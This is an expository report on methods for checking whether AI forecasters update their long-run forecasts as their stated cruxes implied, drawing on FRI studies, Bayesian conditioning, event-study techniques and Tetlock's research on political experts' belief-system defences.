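# Do stated cruxes predict belief change? Checking AI forecasters after their test questions resolve

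## What a stated crux commits a forecaster to

Forecasters disagree widely about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. One common way to work on the disagreement is to ask each of them which nearer events would change their minds, and by how much. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people to do this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at the end of the project, the median member of the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Both groups also named events, mostly due by 2030, that would move their forecasts. Anybody can check whether forecasters do move as they said they would by asking them again once the events have happened or failed to happen.

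Ruth, an invented forecaster, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, at 20% by 2035. She adds that her chance would go from 20% to 40% if an AI model reached a 50% time horizon of one working month by the end of 2027. The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a working day. If METR publishes the one-month result, the simplest expectation is that Ruth will forecast 40%, and most of the difficulty is in saying when that expectation is right.

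The long-run question is the distant question in dispute, here whether AGI will arrive by 2035. X is a crux, a nearer question whose answer the forecaster says would change their forecast on the long-run question. Resolution is the point at which written criteria settle a question as yes or no. Ruth's 40% is a conditional forecast, the probability she gives to the long-run question assuming the crux resolves a given way.

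Researchers use "crux" somewhat differently. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) cites Duncan Sabien's 2017 work for the word and applies it to sub-questions on which a language model's repeated attempts at the same forecast disagree. In *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a good crux is specific, resolvable and informative enough to shift beliefs about the final outcome. For a forecast of a US recession within two years, *CruxBench* prefers a crux about whether investment in AI data centres will stall within six months to one about whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", which nobody could resolve cleanly. Ruth's X is specific and resolvable, but we have only her word that her long-run forecast depends on it.

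Ruth's 40% also doesn't necessarily mean that longer time horizons would cause AGI. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish an all-else-equal forecast, which isolates the effect of the crux itself, from an all-things-considered forecast, which includes whatever the crux would reveal about the world. A new AI law might reduce risk and still raise a forecaster's estimate of that risk, because legislators might pass it only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants made all-things-considered forecasts, and Ruth does the same.

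### The other half of the commitment

Ruth has said what she will think if X happens. Her numbers also fix what she should think if it does not, through the law of total probability:

p = q · p(yes) + (1 − q) · p(no)

Here p is her present forecast on the long-run question, q is the probability she gives to the crux resolving yes, and p(yes) and p(no) are her two conditional forecasts. Suppose p is 0.20, p(yes) is 0.40, and she thinks X has a 20% chance. Then 0.20 = 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × p(no), so p(no) is 0.15. Whether or not she noticed, she has committed to lowering her forecast by five percentage points if 2027 ends without X. She gives that outcome an 80% chance, so a later check will most probably have to look for this small fall.

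The formula also rules out some claims a forecaster might make. If Ruth thought X was 60% likely, she could not forecast 20% overall and 40% given a yes, because the yes branch alone would contribute 24 points. She also cannot say that a yes would double her forecast and a no would leave it unchanged, unless she thinks X has no chance of happening. The possible changes in her forecast, weighted by their probabilities, must sum to zero. For example, a 20% chance of gaining 20 points balances an 80% chance of losing five.

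News about X usually arrives before X is resolved. If by the middle of 2027 Ruth thinks X is 70% likely, and nothing else has changed, her forecast should already be 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 32.5%. If X then happens, her forecast should rise by only another 7.5 points. Someone who compared her forecasts from the week before and the week after would find a small change and might wrongly conclude that she had not updated as she said she would. The comparison has to start from the forecast she held when she named the crux.

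Forecasters do not always give three numbers that are consistent with each other. FRI's researchers dropped thirteen observations, 2% of the total, because the conditional forecasts were logically incoherent. In an example from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an expert first gives a long-run event a probability of about 10%, then estimates the probability of a related event and both conditionals, which together imply 13%. The post treats the mismatch as useful because thinking about the related event has clarified the expert's opinion. That is reasonable for eliciting beliefs, but it complicates a later check. The implied change, which is the change that should follow resolution according to the conditional forecast, now has two possible starting points. So does the update ratio, which compares the actual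 change with the implied one. A researcher who plans to re-ask the expert would do well to choose 10% or 13% at the outset.

### Supposing X and learning X

The formula concerns Ruth's opinions on one day. It does not connect them to the opinions she will hold in 2028. For that we need a rule about how beliefs should change over time, and the standard one is conditioning. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, give it in this form: if someone learns B between time 1 and time 2, and learns nothing else relevant, then for every event A

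Pr₂(A) = Pr₁(A | B)

provided that B had some probability to begin with. In words, the new probability of A equals the old probability of A given B. With B as X and A as AGI by 2035, Ruth's forecast after learning of X should be 40%.

The usual argument that she should obey is that a person who plans to do otherwise will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. Suppose Ruth says AGI by 2035 is 40% likely if X happens, but a bookmaker knows that after X she would settle at 25%. He sells her, for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035, with a full refund if X does not happen. He also sells her, for $3, a ticket that pays $15 if X happens, which is a fair price because she thinks X is 20% likely. If X does not happen, she gets her $40 back and is down $3. If X happens, she collects $15 on the second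 ticket and sells the first back for the $25 she now thinks it is worth. She has paid $43 and received $40, so she is down $3 again.

The bookmaker's scheme works only if he knows beforehand that Ruth will go to 25%, so it shows irrationality only in a forecaster who departs predictably from her stated number. If Ruth ends at 25% because of something neither of them foresaw, no such set of bets exists and she has done nothing irrational. The condition that she learns nothing else relevant excludes such cases, but over two years of AI news it will almost never hold. For example, METR might report the month-long time horizon in the same quarter that several large companies find their AI agents unreliable in ordinary use. Ruth may also learn of X in a way she had not pictured.

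Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, identified a different gap in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He explained a person's degree of belief in p given q as the odds at which they would now bet on p, with the bet valid only if q is true. He warned that this need not be their degree of belief in p after learning q, because learning q might, for psychological reasons, alter their whole system of beliefs. Later in the essay, Ramsey still endorsed conditioning as the way observation ought to change opinion. The two positions are consistent because Ruth's 40% describes how she would bet today and conditioning is a standard for how she should revise her belief tomorrow, and neither is a prediction of what she will do.

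So if Ruth is at 25% after X, she may have learned something else that pulled her estimate the other way, X may have changed how she thinks about AI in general, or 40% may have been a poor guess about her own future view from the start. We can't tell which from her new number alone, so a serious check also needs her reasons. Asking many forecasters helps less than one might hope, because they all read the same news and an unrelated surprise can push them all in the same direction.

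### Why the check matters

People already rely on forecasters' statements of how their beliefs would change, most directly to choose which questions deserve money and attention. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI interviewers asked 24 people, mostly AI experts, what would shift their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if one of their questions ranked among the most valuable. The ranking used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who said what they would come to believe if each question resolved a given way. By this measure, the interview questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

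Value of information measures how much, on average, learning the answer to the crux should reduce uncertainty about the long-run question. Dai and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and one bit for a forecast of 50%. Ruth's 20% forecast has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and resolving X should reduce it by 0.040 bits, or 5.5%. If she would really move only to 25% on a yes, and correspondingly to 18.75% on a no, the value falls to 0.0027 bits. A move a quarter as large as she stated makes the question about a fifteenth as valuable, because value of information grows roughly with the square of the move. The ranking of questions would stay the same if every forecaster exaggerated every crux by the same factor, but if they exaggerate dramatic events more than dull ones, money goes to the wrong questions.

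Cruxes also give structure to debates. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposed views design a test together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) write in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that this method promises to break deadlocked debates. They report that about 34% of scholars who had taken part said that they or their adversary had shifted beliefs, while 24% said neither had and 41% said it was complicated. These answers are recollections, and no forecasts were recorded beforehand, so they cannot show whether anybody's beliefs moved as far as promised.

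Participants in the 2023 FRI project recorded forecasts. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that resolving this question should close about 5% of the gap between the two sides. That figure assumes that both sides will change their forecasts as they said they would. If they don't, the question can resolve without narrowing the gap.

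A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 conditional on an event in 2030 can't be scored for decades, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make such forecasts well. The nearest available test is to ask the forecaster again in 2030. This tests only how well forecasters predict their own beliefs, so Ruth could move to exactly 40% and still be badly wrong about AGI.

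### Direct evidence on AI forecasts

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have gone back to the same AI forecasters after their crux questions resolved and compared their new forecasts with their earlier conditional ones. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. A small trial could start sooner because their list includes one question dated 2026 and four dated 2027, although the written criteria for two of those four set a 2030 deadline.

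The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has re-asked a panel without this design. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, FRI's expert panel answered a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040 for the second time, and also forecast progress on METR's time horizon. Repeating a question measures how much forecasts actually changed, but there is no implied change to compare that with unless the panelists also gave conditional forecasts a year earlier.

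The closest thing to direct evidence is in the limitations section of the 2023 project's report. Participants in the worried group often did not expect to update much if particular AI policies came into force. During the project's two months, however, politicians and the public began paying much more attention to AI risk, and three of the group's eleven members lowered their forecasts of catastrophe, citing policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this apparently inconsistent, and it suggests that people can underestimate how much real events will change their forecasts. But only three people updated this way, and no crux had resolved. A forecaster could also consistently expect any one law to reduce the risk only a little, but expect a much larger reduction if governments in general took the problem more seriously.

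## Comparing the stated change with the change that happened

The missing study would collect the four numbers in the law of total probability, p, q, p(yes) and p(no), from each forecaster while the crux is still open. Once it resolves, the researcher would ask for the long-run forecast again and divide the actual change by the implied change.

Tom, a second invented forecaster, is a sceptic who gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. His crux is whether an official inquiry will find, by the end of 2028, that an AI system caused deaths by evading its operators' control. He thinks this is 20% likely, and says his forecast would be 3% after a yes and 0.5% after a no. These numbers are consistent with his current forecast, since 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. In 2028 an official inquiry makes this finding. The researcher asks Tom for his long-run forecast again, and he says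 1.5%.

Tom said he would rise by two percentage points and he rose by half a point, which is a quarter of the way. The update ratio uses log-odds instead, and gives a somewhat kinder answer:

implied change = ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.48 + 4.60 = 1.12

actual change = ln(0.015/0.985) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.18 + 4.60 = 0.41

update ratio = 0.41 / 1.12 = 0.37

Log-odds are the natural scale because of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. Under that rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the evidence, not on the forecaster's starting probability. Tom's forecasts imply that the inquiry's finding would multiply his odds of catastrophe by about three, and Ruth's imply that a one-month time horizon would multiply her odds of AGI by 2.7. In percentage points her crux looks ten times as important as his (20 points against two), but in log-odds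 it is slightly less important (0.98 against 1.12).

A ratio of 0 means the forecaster did not move, a negative ratio means a move in the wrong direction, and a ratio above 1 means a bigger move than stated. If the inquiry had cleared the AI system and the deadline had passed, the ratio would be calculated the same way, with an implied change of −0.70 (from 1% to 0.5%).

The ratio is sensitive when probabilities are small. If the survey accepted only whole percentages, Tom would have to answer 1% or 2%, and his ratio would be either 0 or 0.63. Small implied changes cause a bigger problem. Somebody who expected to go from 1% to 1.1%, and then went to 1.5% like Tom, would score 4.3. It is therefore unwise to average individual ratios. It is better to plot each person's actual change against their implied change and fit a straight line through zero. The slope is the group's update ratio, and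 people who expected to move a lot count for more.

A slope near 1 can hide opposite errors on minor and major cruxes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, the ratio of actual to stated change will be above 1 for minor cruxes and below 1 for major ones, so a study should report the two separately.

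### When the news comes early

Suppose newspapers obtain the inquiry's draft, and on the eve of publication Tom thinks a yes is 90% likely. As in Ruth's case, most of the move should already have happened. His forecast should be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 2.75%, so a published yes should add only a quarter of a point, about 8% of the implied change in log-odds. If nobody recorded the forecast he held when he named the crux, another remedy comes from economists' studies of how political events affect share prices.

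In an event study, an economist takes the change in a price over a window of time around the event. The price at the start of the window already reflects some chance of the event, so Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, divide by the part of the probability that was still missing:

full effect = observed change / (1 − prior probability)

For Tom on the eve, this is 0.25 / (1 − 0.9), or 2.5 percentage points, which matches the gap between his 3% and his 0.5%. Starting from the day he named the crux gives the same answer, 2 / (1 − 0.2). A late start therefore does no harm if the researcher knows q at that moment, but the later the start, the more precisely they must know it. If Tom's chance of a yes on the eve had really been 95%, the same 0.25-point change would imply a gap of 5 points.

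Snowberg and his colleagues show how much this matters with the 2004 US presidential election. They used prices from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, to track George W. Bush's chances, and compared these with movements in the S&P 500 share index every half-hour. They estimate that his victory raised the index by 2.1%. Without those prices, an economist would have to guess when to start and stop measuring the index, and how probable a Bush victory had been beforehand. Combining three plausible start times, three finish times and three prior probabilities (30%, 50% and 90%) gives 27 estimates, ranging from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one of them is 2.1%.

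Using many events does not fix the problem. For the elections from 1928 to 1996, the estimated average effect of a Republican victory is 1.3% with an assumed prior of 50% every time, but 3.0% with priors from historical betting odds. Errors in the prior add noise to the quantity on the horizontal axis, which flattens the fitted line. The same can happen to the slope across a group of AI forecasters. If their recorded implied changes contain a lot of error, they will look more stubborn than they are.

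The half-hourly method also suggests a check that researchers can run before the questions resolve. By the law of total probability, if Tom's and Ruth's conditional forecasts don't change, every ten-point rise in q should raise p by a quarter of a point for Tom and by 2.5 points for Ruth. A researcher who asks both questions every few months can see whether p and q move together at the expected rate.

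The wording of a crux determines how much belief change is left to measure when the event it names occurs. Dai and colleagues describe a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of that year. The price rose from about 24% to 43% when French police arrested two suspects, but barely moved when formal charges followed four days later.

### When time passes

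Some forecasts change even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet. Her median date, by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is always 13.5 years away, because 0.95^13.5 is about one half. At the start of 2026, her median is the middle of 2039. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2027, her median moves to the middle of 2040, though her view of AI has not changed. If she had kept it at the middle of 2039, she would have become more bullish, because that date now requires a yearly chance of 5.4%.

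Forecasts on questions with a fixed deadline drift too. At the start of 2026 the same person gives a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, and a year later, with one year fewer to go, she gives 37%. That fall of 0.13 in log-odds would cancel nearly half of a crux's implied change of 0.3.

Conditional forecasts need a matching adjustment. Ruth's 40% is her chance of AGI by 2035 if an AI model reaches the one-month time horizon by the end of 2027, and it includes some chance that AGI itself arrives before the end of 2027. Suppose that early arrival accounts for five of her 40 points. If the crux has resolved yes but AGI has not arrived when the researcher returns at the end of 2027, Ruth should say 35/95, or 36.8%, to be consistent with her original forecast. It is simpler to make the original question conditional on the crux having resolved yes and AGI not yet having arrived.

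Tom needs no such care. If his 1% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, a quiet year takes it to about 0.99%.

### When other things happen

Between the two surveys, Tom will read about much more than the inquiry. If his later forecast reflects all of it, the update ratio will include the effect of everything else that happened, as well as the effect of the inquiry.

A researcher can adjust for other news by using a comparison group of people who answer the same long-run question at the same times, but who said beforehand that the inquiry would not change their minds. Suppose their forecasts fall by 0.3 in log-odds over the period, perhaps because safety methods improved. The same news presumably lowered Tom's forecast by 0.3 too, so the inquiry must have raised it by 0.71 rather than 0.41, and his ratio becomes 0.63. This adjustment assumes that the other news affected both groups equally,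 which is doubtful when people who disagree about which events matter also disagree about AI in general. It would be better to match the groups on their starting forecasts.

The alternative is to use a short window, so that little else can happen. This works well for share prices, though one unrelated event can still distort the result. On the night of the 2006 US congressional elections, the S&P 500 drifted down as the Republicans lost the House of Representatives. Snowberg and colleagues point out that a researcher using a conventional event study might have attributed a fall of more than 2% to the House result. A window long enough to include the resignation of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, would have changed the estimate to a rise of more than 2%. When they matched the index to the betting odds through the whole period, they found that the House result had no detectable effect.

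Short windows also suffer from the previous problem, because forecasters may have absorbed most of the news before the window opens. And a crux that resolves no often does so without news on any particular day. In Dai and colleagues' data, 64% of cruxes resolved no because the deadline passed without the event. Ruth and Tom each gave a no an 80% chance, so for them the researcher has little choice but to use a long interval and a comparison group.

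### A check that needs no conditional forecasts

Most people who publish forecasts about AI never say what would change them, but a weaker check is still possible. A person's forecast today should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts they might hold later. This is the law of total probability again, applied to everything the forecaster might learn instead of to one crux. For example, someone who expects to be at 30% next year, on average, should be at 30% now.

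*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a good forecaster's numbers can follow a trend. The rule requires only that her current forecast equal the average of her possible later forecasts, so she can rationally expect a likely fall, just as Ruth could. For example, the forecaster with a constant 5% yearly chance of AGI has a 95% chance of going from 40% to 37% over the next year and a 5% chance of going to 100%, which still averages 40%. In most possible histories her forecast falls every year, even though she makes no mistake.

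Apart from deadlines, a forecast can also drift in one direction because new evidence usually favours the likelier outcome. Lewis imagines someone who in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. The next piece of evidence will probably favour Macron and might raise the forecast to 63%. An unfavourable piece would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. For the expected forecast to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad, so the forecast will usually creep upwards. A run of AI forecasts that all move in one direction is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters were slow to update.

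Trends can still be worth testing over many questions. The LessWrong post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* used about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, to test whether a rise in the median forecast on one day made a rise on the next more likely. It found that a rise made another rise the next day less likely.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the averaging rule into a test that needs only a series of forecasts. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. Uncertainty is largest at 50%. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. For example, someone forecasting whether two tossed coins will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first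 coin lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, she goes straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in her uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved, on average, 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others, which suggests a lasting habit. The method cannot identify which pieces of news people overrated.

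The test is poorly suited to long-run AI questions for two reasons. It can show that a single forecaster moved too much but not that one moved too little, because a rational person may have seen little news. It also needs a total movement of at least 3, by Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb. Tom's 1% has an expected movement of only 0.0099 between now and 2100, so the test would need about 300 separate questions like his, all followed until they resolve.

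The averaging rule also can't detect a forecaster who misjudges her own cruxes. If Ruth would really move only to 25% after a yes and to 18.75% after a no, her average is still 20% and she passes, even though her update ratio after a yes would be 0.29. Only the conditional forecasts reveal this misjudgment, which is why they are collected.

### How many forecasters a study needs

People's answers vary between surveys even when their views have not changed. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds at each survey, someone with a settled view of 1% would answer between about 0.6% and 1.6% two-thirds of the time. The 0.5 is an assumption that makes the calculation possible.

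The actual change is the difference between two noisy answers, so its standard deviation is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. Take a crux with an implied change of 0.3, close to what Ruth's numbers imply if her crux resolves no. A group with an update ratio of 1 will move by 0.3 on average, and a group with a ratio of 0.5 will move by 0.15. The study has to detect a difference of 0.15. With the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference), the number of people is

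n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.71 / 0.15)² ≈ 174

An equally large comparison group doubles the variance, so the study would then need about 350 people in each group.

The answer depends heavily on how much the forecasters promised to move:

| Implied change (log-odds) | Example | People needed, noise 0.5 | People needed, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | odds rise by about a third | 174 | 698 |
| 0.64 | a small risk rises 1.89 times | 39 | 155 |
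| 0.98 | Ruth, after a yes | 16 | 65 |
| 1.12 | Tom, after a yes | 13 | 50 |

The figure of 1.89 is the average update that the people interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues said their cruxes would cause. Panels of a realistic size (the 2023 FRI project had 22 participants) can therefore test dramatic cruxes that come true. They will have trouble detecting the small downward updates that should follow when nothing happens, which is the usual outcome.

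Some evidence suggests that stated cruxes are noisy when they resolve soon. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed the same eight superforecasters twice, two months apart. For questions resolving by 2030, the conditional forecasts from the two rounds had a correlation of only 0.2, and the value-of-information scores calculated from them had a correlation of 0.03. One question scored zero with every respondent in the first round and ranked second in the next. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the conditional forecasts had a correlation of 0.92. Forecasters spent about one minute on each question in the first round and about 20 minutes in the second, and the wording of a few questions changed. Even so, a stated crux that changes this much in two months is an unreliable standard for judging somebody years later.

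All of these figures treat the forecasters as independent, but after a single event they aren't. If we also assume that other news typically shifts the whole panel by 0.3 around the time a crux resolves, one crux isn't enough to distinguish a ratio of 1 from 0.5. The study would need about 31 unrelated cruxes, however many people answered each one.

### What a sound follow-up would record

A good study would ask for all four numbers instead of deriving one from the others. McCaslin and colleagues' surveys asked for p, q and p(yes), and the software prompted people to revise their answers if q × p(yes) was larger than p. Many had trouble with this at first. The team did not ask for q in their earlier interviews and later regretted it, because without q nobody can work out how a no should change an interviewee's forecast. Asking for p(no) as well takes one more question and shows whether the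 forecaster has thought about the more likely outcome.

The researcher should ask the whole set of questions twice before resolution, a few weeks apart. This measures the noise directly. It also lets the researcher calculate the implied change from one survey and the actual change from the other, so that one stray answer doesn't distort both. Suppose a forecaster's settled view is 1%, but in the only early survey she happens to say 0.6%, and 3% if the crux resolves yes. The crux later resolves yes, she ignores it, and she gives her usual 1%. Her update ratio comes out at 0.32 instead of 0, because the stray 0.6% was the starting point for both changes.

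After that, the panel should answer p and q at regular intervals, and it should include people who do not think the crux matters. The researcher should re-ask everybody whether the crux resolves yes or no, and should decide in advance how to calculate the ratio. The forecasters should not see their old answers until they have given new ones, since someone who is reminded that they said 3% can repeat it. The researcher can then show them their old answers and ask whether they accept that the crux resolved, and what explains any difference.

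Such a study could start with questions that resolve quickly. McCaslin and colleagues suggest choosing fields whose important questions resolve sooner, and FRI has already tried conditional trees on the results of baseball games. A trial like this would show whether the procedure works and how noisy the answers are, though forecasters who update as they said they would on baseball may not do so on questions about the end of the world.

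## Political experts who said in advance what would change their minds

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, has already run a study of political specialists that has most of the parts of the check described above. He began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s and recorded enough of their reasoning to work out how far each specialist should move if a forecast failed. He later asked them how far they had moved. The results appear in two papers, from 1998 and 1999, and in chapter 4 of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. They are indirect evidence about AI forecasters, but no other work comes as close to this check.

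In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock recalled that before the Cold War ended, liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms surprised both camps, and advisers on both sides explained the surprise away. If any outcome can be made to fit a view, the people who hold it learn nothing from events. Tetlock therefore wanted people to commit themselves before the events happened.

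### How Tetlock calculated the prescribed change

Tetlock's participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, and his project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. For a typical question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Tetlock tracked changes of mind about events including the survival of Communist rule in the Soviet Union, the end of white-minority rule in South Africa and the possible break-up of Canada.

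For these events, each expert made a forecast and also estimated how likely it was that their own understanding of the situation was right, rather than the most influential rival view. They then estimated how likely each outcome was if their own view was right and if the rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked again how confident they were in their own view. He called this a reputational bet, because the expert stakes some of a view's credibility on an event. In this report's terms, the event is the crux, and the question of whose view is right stands in for the long-run question.

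Suppose that in 1988 Anna, an invented Soviet specialist, is 80% confident in her view that the system is stable, and gives the rival view, that it is brittle, the other 20%. If she is right, she thinks the Communist Party has a 10% chance of losing power by 1993. If her rivals are right, the chance is 50%. The Party loses power in 1991. Bayes's rule then gives her new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(event | own view) / P(event | rival view)

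Her odds were initially 80 to 20, or 4. The event was a fifth as likely under her view as under the rival one, so her odds fall to 0.8, a confidence of 44%. If the Party had kept power, her odds would have grown by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, raising her confidence to 88%.

Tetlock worked out from Anna's other answers that she should move to 44%, whereas Ruth and Tom stated their new forecasts outright. One of his experts could therefore move too little because of poor arithmetic rather than reluctance to change.

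Anna's answers also imply an overall forecast of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%, that the Party will fall. Collins reports that few of the experts reasoned like this unprompted. They nearly always gave odds as if their own view of the world were correct, which in Anna's case would mean saying 10%. Someone who was certain of their own view could never lose a reputational bet, because Bayes's rule leaves a confidence of 100% unchanged whatever happens. Asking about the rival view made the experts put a number on the possibility that they were wrong.

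### How far the experts moved

Tetlock placed experts on a scale he named after Isaiah Berlin's essay "The Hedgehog and the Fox". Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and are readier to criticise themselves. An expert's position on this scale predicted their accuracy better than their experience or politics did.

According to the figures from *Expert Political Judgment* given in LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, foxes whose forecasts failed shifted their views by 59% of the amount Bayes's rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. When forecasts came true, foxes shifted by 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 80%. After a failed forecast, some hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had misled them.

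If we read these percentages as shares of the change in probability, Anna's confidence, which started at 80%, would end up as follows:

| | Party loses power | Party keeps power |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 44% | 88% |
| Anna as a typical fox | 59% | 85% |
| Anna as a typical hedgehog | 73% | 86% |

After the Party's fall, the update ratio would be about 0.63 for the fox and 0.24 for the hedgehog. The fox moves too little in both directions by about the same proportion, so with an 18% chance of a fall, her expected confidence after the event is still almost exactly 80%, as the averaging rule requires. The hedgehog's expected confidence is about 84%, so she can expect to gain four points from the next event before she knows what it will be. If she treats every event this way, she will become steadily more confident whether or not her view is any good.

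Careless answers may explain some of this. Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey, probably often off the top of their heads, with nothing serious at stake. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, argues that experts who had to bet real money would have moderated their positions. Careless answers would flatten the results, as errors in the prior did in the election studies, and could account for part of the missing 40% among foxes.

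They seem less able to account for the hedgehogs. An expert whose first answer happened to be too confident would tend to give a less confident one the next time. That would exaggerate the drop in confidence after a failure and hide some of the rise after a success, which is the reverse of what Tetlock found.

According to Caplan, experts in the data behind the 1999 paper who had been at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Yet the forecasters with the most reason to be surprised remained nearly as confident in their understanding of political causes as the others.

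### The defences

When their forecasts failed, Tetlock's experts usually explained this in a way that left their view of the world intact. He catalogued seven kinds of explanation, which he called belief-system defences, and people who disagree about AI use recognisable versions of most of them.

- **The conditions were not met.** Many forecasts have the form "if this is done, that will follow", and the expert can argue that it was never really done. An economist who expected shock therapy (freeing prices and privatising industry very quickly) to revive a post-communist economy can reply that the government only pretended to apply it.
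- **Something from outside intervened.** The theory was sound, but it did not cover an assassination, or a financial crisis that started in another country.
- **It nearly happened.** This was the defence that interested Tetlock most. Hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991, and some experts who had expected the Communist Party to stay in power argued that the coup would have succeeded if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Some who had expected white-minority rule in South Africa to survive put its end down to the luck of having F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela in charge at the same time.
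- **Only the timing was off.** The outcome is still coming. Tetlock heard this in 2007 from experts on the Iraq War, who said that they would be proved right later.
- **Politics is unpredictable.** Experts who had given high probabilities announced after failing that nobody can forecast such things. Collins remarks that people who had thought themselves good forecasters at the start sounded like radical sceptics by the end. Tetlock's example is a note from Henry Kissinger to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had foreseen the Soviet collapse, conceding that Moynihan had the better crystal ball. This concedes very little, since nobody has to give up a theory for lack of a crystal ball.
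- **It was the right mistake.** The expert erred in the safer direction. Tetlock also heard this one about Iraq, where experts said that their error had been the right one to make in the circumstances.
- **Unlikely things happen.** Someone who gave the Party an 80% chance of surviving can say that the other 20% came up.

Experts who used the defences more tended to change their minds less. Hedgehogs used them more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes, and changed their minds less. The 1998 paper, which focuses on near misses, found a similar pattern. Experts with a strong need for simple, settled explanations were the readiest to say that things had almost gone differently when this protected one of their forecasts. They were also the readiest to reject such claims when they threatened their account of the past. This is a correlation, so we can't tell from it whether the defences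 kept people from changing their minds or whether people who had already decided not to then looked for reasons.

### When a defence is reasonable

Experts who defend a wrong forecast by saying that a failed coup almost succeeded are sometimes right. In his chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), Tetlock's three main questions are how often experts who "got it wrong" use such defences, how well the defences preserve confidence, and whether they are rational.

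Some of the defences cannot justify a small update even if they are true. Bayes's rule already allows for the defence that "unlikely things happen". On her own view, Anna gave the Party's fall a 10% chance, which is why her confidence in that view drops to 44% instead of zero. "The right mistake" is a claim about which error would do less harm, which has no bearing on what is true. An expert who uses this defence to explain an inflated probability is admitting that the forecast was never their real belief. And an expert who concludes that politics is unpredictable should become less confident in every theory of politics, including the one that produced the failed forecast.

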